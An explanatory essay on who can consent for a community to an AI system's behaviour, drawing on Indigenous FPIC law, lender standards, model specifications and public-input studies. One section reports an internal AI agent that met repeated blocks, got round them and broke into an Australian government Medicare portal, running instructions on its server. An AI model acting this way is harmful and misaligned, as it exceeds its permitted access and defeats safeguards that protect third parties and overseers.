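# Who can legitimately consent for a community to how an AI system behaves

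## What is free, prior and informed consent, and how is an AI system's behaviour decided?

Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is a standard in international human rights practice under which an Indigenous people decides whether to accept a measure that affects it, such as a mine, a dam, a relocation or a new law. It makes this decision without pressure, in advance and with full information. Governments, courts, lenders and companies have worked with the standard and argued over it for decades.

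AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer people of many languages and faiths. Their developers currently decide how they respond when a user asks about a sacred story, a disputed border or a religious rule. Several developers also ask members of the public for their views, and some present the answers as a source of legitimacy. But giving a view is different from giving consent. To consent or refuse, a community would need to know which stages of a model's development involve a decision it could accept or reject.

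### What each word demands

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, a group of experts that advises the UN Human Rights Council, interpreted the phrase in *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018). On its reading, an Indigenous people has consented only if its agreement is free, prior and informed, and it states that agreement explicitly.

For consent to be *free*, nobody may intimidate, manipulate or harass the people, or restrict its access to existing services during the talks. The people chooses its representatives under its own laws and customs, and helps design the consultation, including its methods, timetable and venues. It may also decline the talks or withdraw from them. A company that designs the procedure alone and then invites a community to take part therefore does not meet part of this requirement, even if the procedure is scrupulous.

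*Prior* means before any decision that allows the proposal to go ahead. Talks should begin while the proposal is still a concept or a design, and leave the people enough time to absorb the information and decide in their own way.

For consent to be *informed*, the people must know the proposal's nature, size, pace, scope and reversibility, the reasons for it, the compensation on offer and all the harm it could cause. They must get this information in a language they understand. If the proposal is technical, their institutions may need money and training to assess it, and whoever pays must leave those institutions independent.

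*Consent* usually takes the form of a written document signed by a legitimate authority of the people. James Anaya, a former UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples, warned against treating it as a "yes" to a predetermined decision. A people may refuse, withhold consent until the other side fixes the process, or make a counterproposal. It must also have the chance to agree to each relevant aspect of a project. A general statement of support does not meet the standard if it leaves out later phases or the project's full impact.

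### The legal texts and the holders of the right

Two texts are the main sources on free, prior and informed consent. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, adopted its Indigenous and Tribal Peoples Convention, No. 169, in 1989. This treaty binds the states that ratify it, most of which are in Latin America. Governments must consult the peoples concerned about laws and administrative measures that may affect them directly, in good faith and with the aim of reaching agreement or consent. Some states have read this as little more than a duty to consult, which the Expert Mechanism considers too narrow.

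The United Nations (2007) went further in its Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted by 143 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it but have since endorsed it. The Declaration is a resolution and is not legally binding as a treaty is, although courts cite it alongside the Convention.

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples words its consent requirements in two ways. Articles 10 and 29 make consent a condition. Under Article 10, no Indigenous people may be relocated without it, and under Article 29, states must ensure that nobody stores or disposes of hazardous materials on the people's land without it. Articles 19 and 32 instead require states to consult "in order to obtain" consent. Article 19 applies before a state adopts a law or administrative measure that may affect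 the people, and Article 32 before it approves a project affecting their land or resources. Lawyers and governments still dispute whether a refusal under this weaker wording is a veto, which would stop the measure or project.

Other articles matter for AI because they concern the kind of material language models learn from. Article 31 gives Indigenous peoples the right to control their cultural heritage, including oral traditions and literatures, though it does not mention consent. Under Article 11, states must provide redress for cultural and intellectual property that others took without free, prior and informed consent.

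In consultation, unlike consent, one side asks for the other's views but keeps the decision. The Expert Mechanism wants consultation to be a negotiation that aims at consent and gives the people real influence over the outcome, but even a good negotiation can end without agreement. In a case between the Norwegian state and Jovsset Ánte Iversen Sara, a reindeer herder, the Supreme Court of Norway held that national legislation accorded with international law on Indigenous rights. In support, it cited the participation of the Sami Parliament, the elected body of the Sami people, although that participation had not led to consent. The Expert Mechanism objected that rulings of this kind could discourage Indigenous peoples from taking part. They may think it safer to stay away if their participation can be used to support a decision they opposed.

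The right to FPIC belongs to peoples rather than individuals. It rests mainly on self-determination, the right in Article 3 of the Declaration by which a people freely determines its political status and its economic, social and cultural development. It also rests on freedom from racial discrimination, because colonial doctrines had treated Indigenous peoples as unable to own land or decide their own futures. None of the Declaration's provisions on FPIC refers to individuals, and the Expert Mechanism argues that splitting the right among them would defeat its purpose. Even a thousand separate signatures from members of a people therefore do not constitute that people's consent.

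The same basis limits who the standard covers. Patients with a particular illness, residents of a city or followers of a world religion may well have claims on an AI developer, but these texts give them no right to FPIC. For such groups the standard can serve only as a model, and anyone who applies parts of it to them has to justify each part.

### How lenders took it up

International human rights law places the duty to seek consent on states. Companies encountered the requirement mainly through their lenders. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's lender to private business, attaches conditions to its financing, and its *Performance Standards on Environmental and Social Sustainability* (IFC, 2012) made FPIC one of them. Performance Standard 7, on Indigenous peoples, contains this requirement. It applies to groups that show, in varying degrees, four characteristics: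 they identify themselves as a distinct Indigenous group and others recognise them as one, they have a collective attachment to a territory, they have customary institutions separate from those of the wider society, and they have their own language or dialect.

A client, meaning the company responsible for the project, must always disclose information to affected Indigenous communities and consult them, through bodies such as councils of elders as well as with ordinary members. It must obtain FPIC in four circumstances:

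- the project would harm land or natural resources that the community traditionally owns or customarily uses;
- the project would unavoidably relocate the community from such land;
- the project would have significant and unavoidable effects on heritage essential to the community's identity, culture or spiritual life;
- the project would use the community's heritage, including its knowledge, innovations or practices, for commercial purposes.

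The International Finance Corporation (IFC) acknowledges that there is no universally accepted definition of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) and uses a working one. Under this definition, the client (the company IFC finances) and the affected Indigenous community negotiate in good faith. The client documents the process both sides accepted and the evidence that they agreed. The agreement does not have to be unanimous.

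The last of the four circumstances is the most relevant to AI. A company with IFC finance that sold a model built on an Indigenous people's medical knowledge would seem to fall within it. IFC requires less for other local communities. Under Performance Standard 8, on cultural heritage, a client that wants to commercialise their knowledge must consult them, negotiate in good faith, document the outcome and share the benefits, but it is not explicitly required to obtain their consent.

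Other lenders followed. The 2013 edition of the Equator Principles, a framework that 80 financial institutions had adopted, also requires FPIC for projects with adverse impacts on Indigenous peoples. According to the Expert Mechanism, those who seek consent sometimes treat it as a procedural step or a gesture of goodwill, and many guidelines are vague about what happens when Indigenous peoples refuse.

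### How a developer sets a model's behaviour

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. At that stage it will continue almost any text in almost any voice. The behaviour users see comes from further training, and human ratings have long been one of its main inputs. Raters follow the developer's instructions to compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

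In the standard version the reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 70 per cent of raters prefer A, the two scores settle about 0.85 apart, and training pushes the model towards A for everyone, including the 30 per cent who preferred B. Their ratings only narrow the gap between the scores. Because the pooled scores do not record who preferred B, the developer cannot tell from them whether those raters were scattered individuals or nearly all the members of one community.

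Developers also state how they want a model to behave in a document called a model specification. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec and released the first version in 2024. Anthropic calls its own a constitution and describes it, in *Claude's Constitution*, as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, though some specialised models do not fully fit it. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the document in training to produce synthetic data and to rank responses.

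*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a small set of hard rules that apply to everyone, such as the rule against helping a user make a bomb. Most of the rest of the Model Spec consists of defaults, which are what the model does when neither the user nor the operator (a business that builds a product on the model) has asked for anything different. Defaults can look trivial and still contain a moral judgement. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should supply the plan, and first asking the user to consider the ethics of the trade counts as a violation. OpenAI's reason is that the model should respect intellectual freedom and not judge the user. A community with many deaths from smoking might prefer that the model raise the ethics first.

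OpenAI argues that in many cases there is no single morally correct answer that everyone could accept, and that intelligence alone cannot settle which trade-offs to make. Someone therefore has to choose the model's defaults, and OpenAI does this through an internal review. Any employee may comment or propose a change, and dozens have contributed text. Staff from across the company's departments approve the final version. Public criticism and feedback inform the process, but nobody outside the company has a vote in the approval.

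OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The update reorganised the document around five values, including human agency and care, but did not change the division of powers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that it writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, while operators and users direct the model within those limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

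These arrangements complicate any attempt to consent to a model's behaviour. If a community agreed to a default, any user could still override it. The model might also fail to follow the default. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, because training lags behind the text, misses unusual cases and sometimes teaches the wrong lesson. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead, which leaves little time for a people that decides through a long round of meetings.

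### Four requests a developer can make

A developer that approaches a community may want any of four things. *Information* is knowledge that the community has and the developer lacks. An *opinion* is a judgement about what the developer should do. *Agreement* is acceptance of a particular proposal. *Authorisation* is permission, within stated limits, to do something the developer will not do without it.

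Suppose that a developer wants its model to retell the traditional stories of a people that keeps some of them from outsiders.

| Request | What the developer asks | What follows if the people declines |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Which of these stories may outsiders hear? | The developer knows less, and may look elsewhere |
| Opinion | What should the model do when a user asks for a restricted story? | The developer decides without that view |
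| Agreement | Our draft rule is to retell the open stories and withhold the others. Do you accept it? | The developer lacks agreement, and can redraft the rule or adopt it anyway |
| Authorisation | May the model retell these twelve stories for the next two years? | The model does not retell them |

The four questions sound alike and could all come up in a single meeting, but the right-hand column shows how they differ. Consultation can gather information and opinions and may end in agreement, while FPIC at its strongest combines a negotiated agreement with an authorisation. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. These studies collected opinions, some of which led to changes in the text, and OpenAI cautioned that they did not yet reflect broad perspectives. It is a problem when a developer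 collects opinions and later cites them as permission.

A developer that did seek authorisation would inherit four problems from the practice of FPIC. The first is representation. Whoever answers for the people in the example needs a mandate, meaning authority that the community itself has given, with known limits. The second is the veto, since permission means little if the developer releases the feature after a refusal. The third is "manufactured" consent, which Indigenous peoples have complained about to the Expert Mechanism. This is agreement that the other side produces by choosing the signatories, the question, the information or the pressure. The fourth is internal dissent, which remains even when the right body honestly agrees, because some members may oppose a decision that others made in their name. For example, the model would still retell the stories of a storyteller who opposed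 the agreement.

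## Why ask a community rather than each person?

Companies usually ask each person for consent. People tick a box to accept an AI service's terms of use when they open an account, and those who dislike the terms can go elsewhere. This arrangement is attractive because no council or majority can agree on behalf of a member who objects.

The case for asking a community rather than each person rests on three claims. An AI system can affect people who never accepted any terms. Some harms fall on a whole group, including members who had no part in causing them. And when one default affects many people at once, the developer cannot set it differently for each of them. If these claims hold, individual permissions cannot settle every question about a model's behaviour and someone has to decide some of those questions for the group, but the claims do not establish who that should be.

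### People who accepted no terms

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Without an account or password, it used the portal's public reporting page to run instructions on the server. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file.

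Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (2026) that the agent had met repeated blocks and found a way around them. At that stage, investigators had no evidence that it had reached anyone's personal information. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

Neither Services Australia nor the 27 million Australians whose health system the portal describes had accepted terms of use for this agent. Terms of use bind users, and the only user here was OpenAI. The incident shows only that a developer's product can act on people who have no relationship with the developer. It was a break-in, and the blocks already amounted to a refusal, so hardly anyone would say that the problem was a lack of community consent. Less dramatic uses can also affect people outside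 the relationship between developer and user. When a teacher asks a chatbot to explain a minority religion, or a recruiter asks it to summarise an applicant, the believers and the applicant may never have used the service.

### A harm to the whole group

The Havasupai are a Native American tribe who live in the Grand Canyon. In 1989 some members asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, why diabetes was increasing among them, and Martin brought in the geneticist Therese Markow. The tribal council authorised research into a genetic link with diabetes in May 1990, according to *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty*. The form for donors was much broader, allowing researchers to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", according to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* (AI/AN stands for American Indian and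 Alaska Native). The donors believed they were giving blood only for diabetes research.

The researchers found no such link. Research on the samples continued without the tribe's knowledge and covered schizophrenia, inbreeding, and the tribe's migration and origins. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia, hosted by the university, describes these as highly taboo topics in Havasupai culture. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned of the other studies at a dissertation presentation in 2003.

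*Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships* reports that about 400 members signed the form, while *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* gives lower numbers and states that the researchers sought no written informed consent. The conflict between the donors' permission and their council's matters more than the count. If the signatures were valid, each donor had allowed far more than the council had.

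No court decided whether they had. The tribe sued in 2004, and the trial court ruled against it because of how it had given notice of its claims. A divided Arizona Court of Appeals reversed that ruling in 2008 and sent the case back. The university settled in 2010, paying $700,000 to 41 tribe members, returning the samples and agreeing to help build a clinic and a high school. The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon* reported that Markow maintained the claim had no basis and would have failed at trial.

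Better consent forms would have addressed only part of the complaint. The law professor Hank Greely explained in *The Ethics of Our Inquiry* that the Havasupai hold that their ancestors were created in the canyon, and that researchers used their DNA to support an origin in Asia. Even if every donor had read and signed a page describing the migration study, that finding would have concerned members who gave no blood as much as those who did. Removing the donors' names would not have helped either. US regulators exempt research on de-identified samples from the rules on human subjects, but *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* points out that a group can still suffer stigma or other harm if the samples keep its name. Similarly, if a developer strips the storytellers' names from a collection of stories, any reader will still know which community the stories came from.

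This does not mean that a group may forbid whatever offends it. Historians and geneticists often contradict communities' accounts of themselves, and few people think they need permission to do so. The Havasupai had a stronger complaint because the researchers obtained the blood through the tribe's cooperation, for a purpose its council had limited. Similarly, a people has a stronger complaint against a model that retells stories they shared under conditions than against one that reports the archaeological evidence on migration.

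### One default for everyone it affects

A community member can tell a chatbot not to recite a restricted story to her, but her instruction doesn't change what it recites to outsiders, which is what she cares about. The developer has to pick one rule for outsiders, and that rule affects every member of the community.

Asking each person for consent works badly here. Suppose the people has 500 members, and each would independently agree to the retelling with a probability of 99 per cent. The chance that all of them agree is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. A developer that needed everyone's permission would almost never get it, even for a proposal that nearly everyone liked. If it went ahead with permission from only some members, it would override the rest by a procedure it had invented. The remaining option is a collective decision, whether by a council, a vote, an assembly or a parliament.

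Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Right to AI*, reach a similar conclusion from democratic theory. They regard AI as infrastructure, comparable to utilities or schools, and argue that people affected by decisions about it should have a say in them. Having a say is weaker than consenting, however. They also warn that participation is only token when organisers invite people but give them no power to decide.

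### Can a group consent?

Medical researchers debated this question well before developers of language models faced it. In *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research* (2000), the bioethicists Charles Weijer and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed that protections should vary with the kind of community. An Indigenous people may share a culture, a territory and a government, while people with the same illness may have little in common beyond the diagnosis. Weijer and Emanuel argued that a community can consent for its members only if it has a legitimate political authority, and that researchers still need each participant's consent as well. Without such an authority, nobody can consent for the community, but researchers can still consult it, involve it in the work and report the results to it.

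Eric Juengst, another bioethicist, had rejected group permission for population genetics in *Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research* (1998). Geneticists study breeding populations, whose boundaries they discover only by doing the research, so there is nobody to ask beforehand. Asking a tribe or an ethnic group as a stand-in would expose it to risks, such as stigma, from which its prior approval could not protect it. A tribe that refused, for example, might still be described in a study of its neighbours or of members who had moved away. Juengst concluded that individuals might have to protect the groups they care about, and that scientists might have to warn them of the need.

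Morris Foster, Richard Sharp and colleagues replied in 1999, drawing on their work with two Native American communities. They reported that only members of a community can see some risks, because those risks depend on what a finding means within the culture. A university ethics committee, for example, would be unlikely to foresee that a migration study could harm the Havasupai. But they conceded to Juengst that confusing social groups with biological ones causes problems, and they wanted communities to review research without necessarily having a veto over it. In effect, they defended consultation but left open whether research should require a group's consent.

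Juengst's objection about boundaries is somewhat weaker when applied to a model's behaviour, because a user who asks what the Havasupai believe about their origins has named a social group, and a rule for the answer can name the same group. Juengst's doubt about whether refusal protects anyone becomes more serious. If a people refuses to let a story be used, a developer that respects the refusal may still train on the story from an old anthropology book or a neighbouring people's website, and another developer may never ask.

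People who accept group protections have also struggled to put them into practice. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities*, a systematic review, found that many of the 38 guidelines it assessed gave a general aim, such as protecting the community from harm, but no method for achieving it. Some recommended broad consent for "future research", which is close to the wording that caused the trouble in Arizona.

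### Consent assemblies

Weijer and Emanuel's test leaves out most of the people AI affects, because users of a website or people in other people's photographs share no political authority. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose creating a body that could decide for them. They start with the cookie banner, which few people read. It cannot reach a bystander in someone else's picture or cover a use that nobody foresaw when the user clicked.

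As an alternative, Kyi and colleagues propose a consent assembly, a form of citizens' assembly with members chosen by lot. A company or regulator would first submit a written request describing the planned use of data, the reasons for it and its likely impact. A neutral organiser, such as a data protection authority, would then recruit the members. Existing citizens' assemblies typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random and select 30 to 200 of the volunteers so that the panel resembles the population. Kyi and colleagues would also balance the panel by attitudes to privacy. The members would hear from the company and independent experts, discuss the request and, ideally, negotiate terms. They could accept the request, accept it with conditions or reject it, and the organiser would pass on only positions that at least 75 per cent of them supported. A new panel would meet if the technology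 or the law changed.

In one of the paper's two worked examples, a start-up wants to train an image generator and offers to pay several platforms for images that users uploaded years earlier. The users had agreed to "sharing data with third parties", but could not have foreseen this use. The general assembly includes people who never used the platforms, because they may appear in the pictures too, and a separate assembly brings together women and racialised people. The general assembly refuses because the original consent did not cover this purpose.

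Kyi and colleagues invented all of this using speculative design, a method for imagining alternatives to present arrangements. They asked one outside expert on citizens' assemblies whether the examples were realistic. Nobody has held a consent assembly, so the refusal in the story isn't evidence of how real members would decide. The researchers acknowledge that companies might try to influence the members, that the process could be slow, and that individuals would lose some control over their own data.

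Two features of the design need more work. First, companies and regulators that depart from an assembly's decision would have to explain why, and could consider holding another assembly. This is closer to consultation than to consent, though the paper suggests elsewhere that the law could oblige businesses to comply. Second, the paper proposes that individuals be able to opt out. That works for a user with an account, but nobody knows which images a bystander is in, which is the problem that led to the proposal for assemblies.

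The proposal deals mainly with data. Kyi and colleagues also mention content moderation (the rules on what a platform removes) as a possible use, which is closer to a model's behaviour.

### From land to AI

Free, prior and informed consent developed largely around land, and it is harder to apply to a chatbot because the people affected are harder to identify. Engineers can map the valley a dam will flood, and officials can list the villages in it. The people affected by how a model discusses a religion or a language may live on every continent, and no register records who they are. This problem is smallest for peoples with their own institutions, such as the Havasupai, who have an elected council that a developer could contact.

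The difference in rights is harder to resolve. A people that refuses a mine keeps land it already has a claim to, whereas a community that refuses a default limits what a developer may tell other people, who may have a legitimate interest in hearing it. The right in Article 31 of the UN Declaration narrows this difference for Indigenous peoples' cultural heritage. Groups with no such right would have to show how the default harms them and why that harm outweighs the interests of the people asking.

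A people can also study the plan for a mine before the digging starts, but a developer might replace an AI model before a citizens' assembly agrees on a default for it. A full assembly meets for about 20 days, not counting recruitment. Kyi and colleagues partly address this problem by proposing that assemblies decide on a purpose, such as advertising or training an image generator, instead of on one company's product. A community could likewise decide whether any model may retell its restricted stories, and its decision would outlast any particular version. A developer can also reverse a default in days, which is much faster than anyone could restore a burial ground flooded by a mine.

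A dissatisfied ChatGPT user can switch to another assistant, while a villager who leaves to avoid a mine loses what she wanted to protect. If everyone affected by an AI system were a user, the case for collective consent would be considerably weaker. But people whom a model describes to others cannot opt out by closing an account. Withdrawing material can also be harder than it was for the Havasupai, who got their blood samples back, because training spreads a story's influence across a model's parameters and the developer has no separate object to return.

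The analogy with land is therefore strongest where a people with its own institutions holds something a developer wants to use, such as recordings, stories or medical knowledge. It is much weaker where members of a loosely defined group want to control a model's output about them.

### Who else could decide?

Many people would give these decisions to elected governments. Governments have a mandate from voters, can weigh one community's interests against another's and can force a company to comply. Less than seven weeks after Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach, his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It is hard to think of a better authority over an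 agent that breaks into public servers.

The same solution is less convincing for a small people's sacred stories. States approved many of the mines and dams that led Indigenous peoples to demand a right to consent, often with the support of a voting majority. Mushkani and colleagues rank government control third of four tiers of public involvement, above control by companies, and argue that participation from below strikes a better balance than state-centred models. But governments and communities can overlap. The Havasupai council is itself an elected government, and its dispute with Arizona State University was about whether researchers had to keep to the limits it set. The practical question is which government has authority over which behaviour, and this is harder to answer when a single default applies in a hundred countries.

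Personal settings make group consent unnecessary for a large class of defaults. If a model's tone, its use of religious language or its readiness to discuss alcohol affects only the person in the conversation, that person should choose, and a community that chose for her would take away a freedom she could easily have. Settings are not enough when a default affects someone outside the conversation, who cannot change it. Before asking a community about a default, a developer could therefore check whether everyone it affects can change it for themselves, which will be true of most defaults.

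The third alternative puts accountability ahead of consent. Its supporters can argue that consent sometimes protects the wrong party, as a broadly worded form could have done in Arizona. They can also cite the Medicare incident, where the clearest failure came after the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company told Services Australia only on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after it happened, in an email to an inbox for public tip-offs. Australia's planned regulator could penalise companies that do not report incidents rapidly or that refuse independent checks of their models. The review also suggested making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model it developed from causing harm. These measures would protect people who never hear of an assembly, without depending on finding the right signatory.

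Holding a company accountable still requires a standard to judge it by. Anyone can recognise a break-in to a server as wrong without asking the owner, but an outsider cannot tell from reading a story that a people restricts it, or that a study of migration touches a taboo. A regulator could punish a developer for retelling restricted stories only after someone with the authority to say which stories are restricted had told the regulator.

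## How do AI developers gather public input on model behaviour?

When developers ask outsiders how a model should behave, they mostly ask samples of the general public, their own users and invited experts. These people answer for themselves, and the developer decides what to do with the answers. Two schemes with the same number of participants can give them very different amounts of influence, depending on how the organisers recruited people, what they showed them, how answers became rules or training data, who approved the result and whether the model's behaviour changed.

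### A constitution from public statements

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They trained a model on the most widely supported rules. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) reported the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* and believed that theirs was the first language model fine-tuned, or further trained, on principles collected from the public.

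The experiment used Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic had developed earlier. In this method, a language model makes many of the comparisons that human raters would otherwise make, picking the answer that better fits a written principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". A developer can therefore change the training by changing the list of principles, and a member of the public can contribute an ordinary sentence instead of thousands of ratings.

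The survey company PureSpectrum supplied 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and geography. Its tools did not cover race, so the researchers could not balance the sample on it. They also excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They thought the filter would do little harm, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023. But if a similar share passed the filter, it excluded about two-fifths of adults, even though a chatbot can affect them too.

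Participants used a modified version of Polis, an online tool on which people vote on short statements that other participants have written. The researchers told participants that the process would produce rules for training an AI chatbot. Participants could agree with, disagree with or pass on each statement, and after 30 votes they could add their own. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements because people in the pilots had been confused without examples. They based seven on principles that Anthropic already used. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

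The researchers then cut the 1,127 statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and proposals that seemed irrelevant. They judged "The AI should report illegal activity" irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. They ranked the remaining statements by a consensus score, which is lower if any one group of like-minded participants rejects the statement, and took statements from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose 95 to match the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, because they feared that training might fail on a list of a very different length.

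Three people independently merged overlapping statements and settled their differences by discussion. The team then reworded each statement as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Huang and colleagues acknowledge how much judgement these steps took, and they published the data so that others could try different choices. The procedure did not let participants approve or reject the finished constitution.

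Participants agreed more than one might expect. On the researchers' index of polarisation, where 0 means unanimity and 1 an even split, the median statement scored 0.25, which is a seven-to-one split if nobody passes. Some of this agreement may be because people wrote statements that few would oppose, such as that a chatbot should be respectful.

About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public one put more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and it included principles on making answers easy to understand and suitable for people with disabilities, which Anthropic's did not specifically cover. It also tended to describe what the model should do, while Anthropic's tended to list what it should avoid.

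### Did the public's rules change the model?

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Both had the same initial training data, human ratings for helpfulness and number of training steps, so any systematic difference between them should come from the constitutions. The models were close in general ability and in how the people who tried them judged them.

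| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language questions (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, Elo points | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo points | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo points are calculated from how often raters preferred one model to another. A gap of 22 points means raters would choose the higher-scoring model about 53 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues call that gap only just significant. They label the measure "harmlessness" in the text but "harmfulness" in the results table, so it is not certain which model the raters found safer.

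The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers measured it with BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer. The public model scored as less biased in all nine categories, and the drop was comparatively large for disability. That fits the public's principle about people with disabilities, but the researchers did not train a model without that principle to test whether it caused the drop.

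A second test compared the models' answers to opinion surveys with those of Americans from "very conservative" to "very liberal". The public model resembled every group slightly less than the standard model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points, even though its rules came from a representative sample. The researchers attributed this to the public's request for impartiality, which led the model to decline more often to give a political opinion, whereas people answering a survey seldom decline. This suggests that agreement with the public's opinions is a poor test of such schemes, because people may want a chatbot to keep out of politics.

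The pattern reversed on factual controversies. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the standard model refused to answer and the public model set out the evidence that it was real. The researchers chose such prompts to bring out differences, so the examples do not show how often the models diverged in ordinary use. The study also did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution. When two of the public's principles conflicted, the model had to trade them off itself.

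The researchers and Anthropic kept the final decision, and Anthropic continued to use its own constitution for Claude. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one principle from this research, on disability rights.

### Ranking answers instead of writing rules

In a study published in August 2025, OpenAI asked people to judge answers that a chatbot might give, and worked out from their judgements how the rules in its Model Spec might need to change. Participants did not propose rules and were not asked to read the document. The advantage of this method is that most people can say which of four replies to a grieving user they prefer, while few could say how to amend a long technical document.

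According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries and originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, Chile, India and Kenya. They had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. The English requirement excluded most speakers of small languages, including members of Indigenous peoples who might object most strongly to what a model says about them, even though the study was about defaults that apply worldwide.

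Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests from imaginary users. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) later published the requests. One user asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, and another asked how a manager could legally avoid hiring women. OpenAI had built the requests around 12 principles in the Model Spec that people could plausibly see as subjective, such as fairness, empathy and the treatment of erotica. It chose the requests in advance, so participants could not raise subjects of their own.

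Participants ranked four possible answers to each request and gave their reasons. OpenAI says it generated three of the answers to reflect different opinions about the best reply and took the fourth from GPT-4o, one of its models at the time. Participants also scored ready-made criteria for a good answer and could write their own.

To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec, and called this setup the Model Spec Ranker. On average, participants agreed with the ranker about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

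The 80 per cent figure measures participants' agreement with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec, not their approval of the Spec itself. OpenAI warns that the Spec leaves a lot open to interpretation and that a different model might rank the answers differently. It also says the ranker's earlier training included data on human preferences, which probably affects how it interprets the rules. Some of the agreement could therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. If OpenAI measured agreement by comparing pairs of answers, as is common with rankings, a random ranking would have scored 50 per cent.

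### From rankings to the Model Spec

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed rules. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the cases where participants and the ranker differed, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a reasoning model then checked whether the participants' written reasons supported, contradicted or did not address each change.

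The researcher noticed things the automated version missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to pick up on an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But no researcher can read a million people's responses this way, so a larger study would have to rely more on automation. OpenAI wrote that a key goal was "increasing legitimacy behind how we shape how models behave", but conceded that a process with many automated parts might not provide enough legitimacy, because people find those parts harder to interpret.

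OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals internally against product changes already under way, safety policy, and risks that a ranking exercise does not capture, such as mass manipulation. They separated clarifications, where OpenAI already intended what participants wanted but had worded the Spec loosely, from changes of principle. OpenAI also said it was less likely to change rules that ranked higher in the Spec's order of authority. Public input therefore has the most influence on defaults that users can already override, and the least on hard rules.

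OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary by an AI consultancy, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted, which clarified a rule on political content without changing its principle. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows political content written "for an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and adds that this applies regardless of the topic, politician, party or campaign.

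OpenAI did not adopt two more ambitious proposals. Many participants favoured letting the model write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI set this aside because of the risk of targeting individuals at scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI accepted in principle but deferred until it had done more research and product work. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of what OpenAI adopted and declined.

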